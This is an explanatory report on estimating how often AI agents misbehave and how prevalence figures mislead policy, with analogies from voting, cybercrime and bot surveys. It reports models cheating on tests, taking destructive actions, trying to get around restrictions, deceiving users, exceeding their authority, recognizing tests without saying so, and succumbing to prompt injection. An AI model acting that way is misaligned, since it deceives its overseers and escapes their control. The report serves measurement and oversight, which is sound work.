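### Tests built to provoke misbehavior

A test can give every model the same tasks. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

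The comparison suggests that the two models behave very differently when they have an opportunity to cheat. To convert such a rate into a prevalence, a researcher also needs to know how often real work offers that opportunity:

prevalence = share of real runs with the opportunity × rate of cheating in those runs

If one real run in 1,000 resembled the scenarios, and the models behaved in those runs as they did in the scenarios, prevalence would be 0.0008% for Astra and 0.063% for Flash. If half of all real runs resembled the scenarios, prevalence would be 0.4% for Astra and 31% for Flash. The ratio between the models stays the same only if their users give them similar work.

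Runs of the same scenario also tend to have similar outcomes, so adding a few new scenarios could change a model's average considerably, no matter how many runs it is based on.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses another unit, the capability evaluation. It reports cheating in all of its evaluations, but an evaluation counts if any cheating occurs in it, so the share of runs with cheating could still be small.

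Mythos Preview misbehaved at much higher rates in tests than in real use. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the final model took destructive actions in 0.8% of cases in a test that imitated production systems. When Anthropic had the model continue coding sessions that already contained prepared steps, the rate was 18% to 25%. In real use, the monitor found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. The definitions and units differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the tests put the model in situations where trouble was likely.

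The results of hijacking tests also depend on the attacker, and they measure how often attacks succeed rather than how prevalent hijacking is. Anthropic's September card reports three tests of prompt injection against Claude Fable 5.1 without its special safeguards against such attacks. A fixed set of attacks succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts. A program that had learned to attack the test scenarios succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, and a stronger version of it succeeded in 56.9%.

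The 9.3% rate mostly reflects the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another safeguard redirected requests that looked like hacking from Fable to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. Users would experience the same redirection, so the combined rate is relevant to the product, but it could easily mislead someone comparing the models themselves.

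### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite, often without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

Let w be the share of tests that the model recognizes, and let r₁ and r₀ be its rates of misbehavior when it does and doesn't recognize them. The measured rate is:

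measured rate = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₀

If the model recognizes a random 29% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is 71% of r₀, the rate without recognition. A measured rate of 1% would then mean an r₀ of 1.4%. This correction is small compared with the others in this field.

However, the model is unlikely to recognize tests at random. If the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehavior are also the least realistic, the model may recognize the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave. In the worst case, it would have misbehaved in all the tests it recognized (29% of the total), and the rate would have been 30% instead of the measured 1%. Researchers therefore need to know which tests the model recognized, as well as how many. The bias can also go the other way, since a model that recognizes a test may act more recklessly than it would with a real user.

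Anthropic tried to measure how recognizing tests affected the model's behavior by suppressing the internal patterns linked to that recognition and rerunning the tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is some evidence that recognition had not hidden a large amount of deception. But Anthropic didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests, and it acknowledges having no direct evidence that the technique would reliably reveal misbehavior that appears only when a situation seems real.

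### Tests built from real sessions

Developers can also make tests harder to tell apart from real use. Before releasing Mythos Preview to its own staff for agentic work, Anthropic ran the model on a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents. It also used copies of its internal code in some tests and started others from recorded sessions with employees.

Some of these tests continued sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of Mythos Preview had already behaved badly. They are good for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but their failure rate isn't a prevalence, because the sessions were chosen for their outcome. Anthropic also points out that a new model that behaved just as badly, but in different situations, would look better than its predecessors, because the tests come from situations in which those predecessors had behaved badly.

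A company could avoid this by selecting sessions at random from last month's work. It would let the new model continue each one and apply the inclusion weights to the results. Two problems would remain. If the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording no longer contains the right tool response, so the company has to simulate it or run a copy of the original system. People may also give a more capable model different tasks.

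Detecting rare behavior takes many sessions. Anthropic's first round of tests on Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours and missed the most concerning behavior that the company eventually found, which appeared only in monitored internal use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of the worst behavior, the difficulty of simulating very long sessions, and the small number of people who had access during the test.

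Anthropic relies on data from real use because it avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic concedes that its internal use is less varied and less hostile than a set of designed tests, so it could miss behavior that appears only in strange situations.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

Neither monitoring nor testing can directly measure a behavior too rare to appear in the sample. Two papers try to estimate such probabilities anyway.

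*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examined how often a small language model would pick a particular next token (a word or part of one) when its inputs came from a known distribution. This is a much simpler problem than predicting an agent's behavior. Wu and Hilton ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

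Importance sampling was the most accurate approach. It deliberately draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights each result by the input's original probability divided by its probability in the new sample, on the same principle as inclusion weights. A second approach, which extrapolated from the model's internal activity, was less accurate but still more accurate than counting outputs in a random sample. These methods don't transfer directly to agents, because the models had no more than four layers and nobody can write down the probability of every input a real agent might receive.

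Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They observed that some queries are much more likely than others to produce a behavior, and that the riskiest queries in a small sample can be used to predict the riskiest in a larger one. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected use of the model.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that the model responds with the behavior. For an exact piece of text, this can be calculated from the model's own output probabilities. For a broader behavior, researchers run the query many times and judge the responses.
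3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that these points will lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Fit that line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there gives the highest p to expect among n queries.

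Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the highest p at 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest at 10⁻⁹. Going from the tenth to the first reduces the exponent from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast keeps dividing by 1.5:

| Queries | Highest probability for any query |
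|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 queries could, once widely used, receive a query that produces the behavior one time in 60. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. When they forecast how likely the riskiest query was to produce dangerous information, they were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time.

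That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but less useful for measuring the risk. The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If the tenth-highest probability in the example were 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 340 rather than 1 in 60.

Prevalence per query is the average of p over all queries, not the highest value of p. In the example, the average over the 1,000 sampled queries is about one in 800 million. Extending the line to all possible queries gives an average of about one in 7.5 million, some 100 times as high. Nearly all of the expected misbehavior comes from queries too rare to appear in the sample, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the line still holds for those queries.

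The line's predictions will hold only if future queries come from the same distribution as the sample and the model stays the same. Attackers who search for dangerous queries break the first assumption. The line also can't predict a behavior whose trigger never occurs in the sample. Anthropic once trained a model to misbehave only under a condition that its tests didn't create, and the tests failed to detect the misbehavior. For agents, estimating a small p in step 2 can also require thousands of complete runs with working tools.

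### Incidents without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* doesn't estimate a rate. Of its 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review.

Percentages calculated from the collection therefore describe only the cases in it. The agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone in 25 cases (57%), but the share of all incidents that involve deception could be different, because deceptive cases are more interesting and harder to find. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which mostly reflects how much each company published. Ranking companies by number of incidents would make the one that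 disclosed the most look worst.

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. In five of the cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. Even without a rate, these cases show that a quick look at an agent's work is not always enough.

A count of zero in the collection is much weaker evidence. METR reports that no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. But an agent that erased the evidence would probably not appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

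The collection can also improve measurements made elsewhere, because a company could test its own monitor by planting harmless copies of the 44 cases.

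## How prevalence figures mislead policy

Legislators, regulators and company directors usually see a prevalence figure without the data behind it. Figures on voting, cybercrime and fake accounts have misled them for years, and some published figures on AI agents contain the same errors.

### Wrong answers and non-citizen voting

In 2014, Jesse Richman, Gulshan Chattha and David Earnest used a very large US election survey to estimate how many non-citizens vote, and concluded that some do. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), two of whom run the survey, replied in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that citizens who ticked the non-citizen box by mistake could explain the whole result.

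One paper gives the example of a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in 1,000 gives the wrong answer about citizenship, about 19 citizens are counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of those 19 will have voted. A researcher would find that 13 of 519 "non-citizens" voted, or 2.5% (the paper prints 2.8%), even if no real non-citizen did.

Some people took the survey in both 2010 and 2012, so their answers could be compared. Twenty of them said they were citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012, so at least one of each person's two answers was almost certainly wrong. Voting records showed that three of these 20 had voted in 2010, while none of the 85 people who said they were non-citizens both times had. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the likely share of non-citizens who vote is zero.

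That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 85, because by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The 20 people who changed their answers are also puzzling, because if all of them were ordinary citizens, we would expect about 14 to have voted, but only three did. Some may have been non-citizens who gave the wrong answer in 2010.

In *Learning from Small Subsamples without Cherry Picking*, Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016) accept that small errors can badly distort estimates for small groups. But they argue that there is still significant evidence that some non-citizens voted after allowing for such errors in several ways, including asking people twice. Even if they are right, a dozen wrong answers are enough to produce a rate of 2.5%, so the survey is a poor basis for any specific percentage.

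StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) has a simpler example. Of 5,340 American women who reported a pregnancy in a respected health survey, 45 (0.8%) also said they were virgins.

The same error can distort what researchers learn about adversarial agents as well as how many they count. If reviewers in the example of a million agents wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless agents as adversarial, about 91% of the agents they flag are harmless. A report on what adversarial agents typically do would then mostly describe harmless ones.

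### Outliers and cybercrime losses

Some surveys add up losses instead of counting cases, which makes them even more sensitive to a wrong answer. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million. Each dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. Understatements can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

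In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. It had discarded two answers that it didn't believe, which would have added another $37.3 billion. Its estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. With the two answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, and the apparent drop that year would have disappeared.

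Florêncio and Herley describe two further problems with surveys of rare events. If victims are five times as likely to respond as other people, the estimated share of victims is about five times too high. If 1% of people are victims while another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases could be invented.

The best-known figure of this kind is the security company McAfee's estimate that cybercrime costs the world $1 trillion a year. SecurityWeek's *The Myth Of That $1 Trillion Cybercrime Figure* reports that President Obama used it in a 2009 speech. The director of the National Security Agency and two senators sponsoring a cybersecurity bill later repeated it. According to a McAfee spokesman, the company had multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies. ProPublica found that the Purdue University researchers McAfee credited with analyzing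 the data questioned the result, and one was "kind of appalled" to see it in the news.

McAfee stood by its figure. Symantec, a rival that had published an estimate of $388 billion, told SecurityWeek that self-reported data is a standard research method and that its samples were nationally representative in 24 countries. But even a representative sample can misestimate total losses if a few people suffer most of them, because it may include only one or two of those people.

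Surveys can't be used to follow trends when two answers can triple the total, as they could in the identity theft surveys. This applies even if an organization keeps using the same method, which experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* said would let trends emerge despite inflated totals.

### An undefined category and AI-driven ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues), an April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, examined ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It reported that AI-enabled groups were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. The summary turned this into the claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

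The researchers labeled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, without examining individual attacks for signs of AI. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that the report doesn't define "AI-enabled" and that none of the US government advisories it cites mention AI.

The denominator is wrong as well. Another table in the paper lists the ten leading "AI-associated" ransomware groups, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The "total recorded ransomware events" therefore appear to leave out every other group. The result depends entirely on which of the ten count as AI-enabled:

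| Groups counted as AI-enabled | Attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---:|---:|
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |
| The paper's eight, without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| The paper's eight | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| All ten in the table | 2,811 | 100% |

Unit 42 found FunkSec's ransomware among AI-enabled malware on customers' computers. LockBit, the largest group, alone changes the share by 29 percentage points.

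The paper attracted little criticism for months. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" the attacks. In late October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said the claim about them was untrue. MIT Sloan then removed the paper from its website.

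Siegel responded that a revision was under way and that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can start preparing. The second point is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places. The paper's data don't support the first point. Applying the same method to its 2023 figures gives 2,262 of 2,751 attacks, or 82%, so the share fell slightly in 2024.

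Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI-based tool for measuring cyber risk. That is a good reason to check the definition, but it doesn't make the figure wrong, and security companies hold much of the data on attacks.

### The wrong unit and the 65% survey

In August 2026, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). According to TechInformed, the behavior had a measurable impact at 29% of companies, and at 36% someone caught it before it did. Just over a third knew of no case, and 1% were unsure.

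The 65% is a share of companies, and a company counts if even one of its agents ever acted out of scope. Suppose each agent has the same independent probability r of having done so. A company with k agents then has at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. Setting this to 65% gives:

| Agents per company | Share of agents that acted out of scope |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 50 | 1 in 48 |
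| 1,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,500 |

Many of the companies ran dozens of agents, so the second row is probably the most accurate for them. But 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, so nobody can calculate the actual share.

The survey also sets almost no limit on prevalence per agent unless cases are assumed to be independent. With 1,000 agents per company, its results are compatible with anything from about one agent in 1,500, if each affected company had a single case, to 65% of all agents, if every agent at those companies acted out of scope.

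News coverage added errors of its own. SC Media's *65% of enterprises see AI agents acting outside of scope* said that agents "are frequently operating outside their intended parameters", although the survey didn't measure how often any agent does so. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gave the 29% as a share of the companies with a case, which would be only 19% of all companies.

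EMA's Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, presents the survey as evidence of a gap between companies' written policies and what they enforce. A share of companies is the right measure for that purpose, but the figure describes only organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Acting out of scope also isn't necessarily adversarial, since an agent may open a file it doesn't need without harming anyone.

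A similar survey cited by the Cloud Security Alliance asked organizations how often their agents exceed their permissions. Only 8% said never, while 53% said occasionally or sometimes. This is a little more informative, but "sometimes" could mean once a year or once an hour.

### A contested detector and Twitter's bots

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and then tried to withdraw, arguing that the company had far more fake accounts than it admitted. Twitter had told investors that fewer than 5% of the daily users who see its ads were fake or spam. According to TechCentral, Twitter's reviewers manually checked thousands of randomly chosen accounts, using public and private data.

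The other estimates used different populations and detectors:

| Who made the estimate | Method | Share judged fake or spam |
|---|---|---:|
| Twitter | Human review of random daily users | Under 5% |
| Musk, May 2022 | Not stated | At least 20% |
| Cyabra, a data company, May 2022 | Public data | 13.7% |
| Cyabra, for Musk | Twitter's data feed | 11% |
| Another firm, for Musk | Not stated | 5.3% |
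| Musk's countersuit | Botometer, on visible accounts | 33% |
| Surge AI | Human review of 250 active accounts | 2% |

Firms advising Musk estimated the share of fake accounts on Twitter at 5.3% and 11%. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022) reports that Twitter's lawyer used these figures in court to argue that Musk had no basis for calling the share "wildly higher" than 5%. KVIA reports that the firms gave 90% confidence for the lower figure and about 80% for the higher one.

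Musk's countersuit relied on Botometer, a public tool that scores how much an account resembles a bot. SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims* reports that Musk's team judged a third of visible accounts to be fake and inferred that at least 10% of daily users were bots. Kai-Cheng Yang, a researcher who worked on Botometer, questioned the team's method. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* reports that the tool had once scored Musk's own account 4 out of 5, and that its scores for that account varied widely from day to day.

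One odd score doesn't establish a detector's false-positive rate, but a modest rate could explain much of the gap. Suppose 5% of accounts are fake and a detector catches 90% of them. It would flag about 10% of all accounts if it wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones, and a third if it wrongly flagged 30%.

Small human reviews couldn't settle whether fake accounts made up just under 5% of Twitter's daily users, in line with Twitter's figure, or 10%, the figure in Musk's countersuit. Musk proposed checking 100 random followers of Twitter's own account (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). Finding five fake accounts in such a sample would give a confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, which covers both figures. Followers of one account also aren't a random sample of daily users. Surge AI's *How would you measure the prevalence of Spam/Fake accounts on Twitter?* found 6 spam-like accounts among 250 such followers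 and 5 among 250 active accounts. It reported an interval of 0.5% to 2.4% for the followers, but 6 out of 250 gives about 0.9% to 5.2%.

Twitter's method was the best of these because it sampled the right population and its reviewers could see private data. Its published figure was still not very informative, because the 5% upper limit hadn't changed since 2013 and the share of fake accounts could have risen from 1% to 4% without affecting it. Reviewers may also have missed fake accounts that looked real.

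In March 2026, a jury found that Musk had misled investors with tweets about Twitter's bots and his deal to buy the company, but it rejected two of the four fraud claims (Poritz and Feeley, 2026, *Musk misled Twitter investors before 2022 buyout, jury says*). Musk had testified that he believed Twitter's executives lied about the number of fake accounts. The Next Web's *Judge upholds the verdict that Musk defrauded Twitter investors* reports that the judge later let most of the verdict stand, and that damages could reach $2.6 billion. The verdict was about Musk's statements, so it doesn't establish how many accounts were fake.

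### Rising counts and counts of zero

A regulator that starts collecting incident reports will probably see the number of reports rise, whatever the agents do. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in the first year and companies report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. In the second year, agents cause 500 incidents and companies report 40%. The regulator receives 200 reports and may conclude that the problem has doubled when it has halved. *Scheming in the wild* reports a 4.9-fold rise, but this may not mean that agents have become more likely to scheme, because wider use of agents, more public attention and better detection can also raise the count.

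A prevalence estimate can track trends reliably even when its level is wrong. A COVID-19 survey run through Facebook overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. *Big data, big problems* (2021) defended the survey on the grounds that it was meant to detect trends quickly, and could do so despite biases as long as they changed slowly or not at all. This defense is fair for a survey that asks similar people the same questions every week, but weaker for AI agents, because companies keep changing their models and detectors. A company that replaces a detector can run the old one alongside it for a few months to see how much of any rise comes from the new detector.

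The opposite error is to conclude that no cases exist because none were found. The 85 consistent non-citizens are one example, and OpenAI's report of no alerts at the highest severity could be misread the same way. Companies in the EMA survey that knew of no out-of-scope behavior may have had none, or may have lacked the records to notice it.

A count of zero incidents is especially weak evidence that no information was stolen. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University told Communications of the ACM that a company may not discover that an intruder copied its research, which could turn up a year later in a competitor's product.

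### Low prevalence and severe harm

Prevalence measures how common a behavior is, but total harm also depends on how much damage each case does. Consider two behaviors in a population of a million agents:

| Behavior | Prevalence | Agents | Harm per agent | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Making small unauthorized purchases | 1% | 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 |
| Giving attackers access to customer accounts | 0.001% | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |

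If one behavior is a thousandth as common as another but does a hundred times as much total harm, a regulator who ranks the two by prevalence would address the less harmful one first.

A count of malicious skills can also mislead policy if it ignores how widely each one is used. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, told Communications of the ACM that a single botnet, or network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. He argued that arresting the few people responsible would be more efficient than expecting several hundred million users to run protective software. A malicious skill that 100,000 agents have installed may deserve more attention than 1,000 malicious skills that nobody uses.

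Measuring severity brings back the problem of outliers, because a few large cases determine the total. Florêncio and Herley cite the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which handled this by drawing 3,824 households with equal probability and adding 438 from two much wealthier groups. A regulator could likewise take a separate, heavier sample of AI agents with access to payments or medical records. Investigators should also confirm each very large loss before multiplying it by an inclusion weight.

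### What a wrong estimate costs a regulator

Suppose a regulator is considering a safeguard that costs $5 per agent each year and prevents half the harm from adversarial agents, each of which does $10,000 of damage on average. The safeguard pays for itself if prevalence is above 5 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.1%. For a million agents:

| True prevalence | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
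| 0.01% | $0.5 million | $5 million | −$4.5 million |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 1% | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |

If the regulator believes an estimate of 1% when the truth is 0.01%, companies waste $4.5 million. If it makes the opposite mistake, society loses $45 million that it could have saved. In this example, a regulator who thinks prevalence must be either 1% or 0.01% should require the safeguard if the probability of 1% is above about 9%. A more expensive or less effective safeguard would raise this threshold.

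A large error in a prevalence estimate doesn't always change a policy decision. Suppose a regulator intervenes when prevalence exceeds 0.1%. If the true value is 0.5%, an estimate of 5% is ten times too high but still leads to the right decision. But the regulator would wrongly decide not to intervene if it relied on an estimate of 0.05% when the true value was 0.2%. Before paying for a more precise estimate, a regulator should therefore work out which values would change its decision.

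Overestimates cause harm that such a calculation leaves out. Scanners flagged 46.8% of ClawHub skills, and a regulator who assumed all of those were malicious might shut down a mostly harmless marketplace. Inflated figures can also draw money away from more common problems. Beaumont, whom Gooding quotes, argued that evidence from real ransomware cases pointed to stolen passwords and missing login protections, and that companies should concentrate on those.

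Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates, because people who don't know they were harmed don't complain. Experts who defended cybercrime surveys to Communications of the ACM worried that without some sense of the scale, organizations that had not yet had a problem would assume they were unlikely to have one. A documented case or a minimum count can address this legitimate worry without an invented total.

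People who publish prevalence figures often have an interest in the result. A company that sells protection benefits from a high figure, while a company that runs a platform usually benefits from a low one. Policymakers should ask both for the same information.

### What a published figure must state

The two-phase sample described earlier, with 500 flagged and 5,000 unflagged agents, provides nearly everything a reader needs. A company could publish the result like this:

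| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 agents active on the company's platform |
| Unit | Agents, each counted once however many of its runs were affected |
| Definition | Sent a user's private data to an outsider without permission |
| Detector error | 10,089 agents flagged; reviewers confirmed 4 of 500 chosen at random |
| Review of unflagged cases | No cases among 5,000 chosen at random |
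| Estimate and interval | 81 agents (0.008%), with a 95% interval of about 20 to 1,100 |
| Date | March 2–8, 2026 |

The interval is conservative because its upper end is the sum of the upper limits for the flagged and unflagged groups. Most of its width comes from the unflagged agents. A company that published only "81 agents" would hide that the data are consistent with more than ten times as many.

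The definition should include a few borderline examples and say whether each counts. If the company used planted cases, it should publish how many the detector and the reviewers caught, since a random sample can't reveal behavior that reviewers fail to recognize. If the figure will guide spending, readers also need to know how severe the confirmed cases were and how many people they affected.

Florêncio and Herley would also require loss estimates to include the median, or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. In one 2007 survey of phishing, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857, a sign that a few large claims accounted for much of the total. They recommend ignoring any survey that doesn't disclose its method.

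Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) concludes that even surveys that ask people about things they know, such as their budget, aren't very useful. It suggests asking whoever presents a survey how they overcame the problems that Florêncio and Herley identified. A commenter on the post, apparently one of the two, recommends admitting ignorance when nobody knows the answer, instead of offering "impressive sounding numbers".
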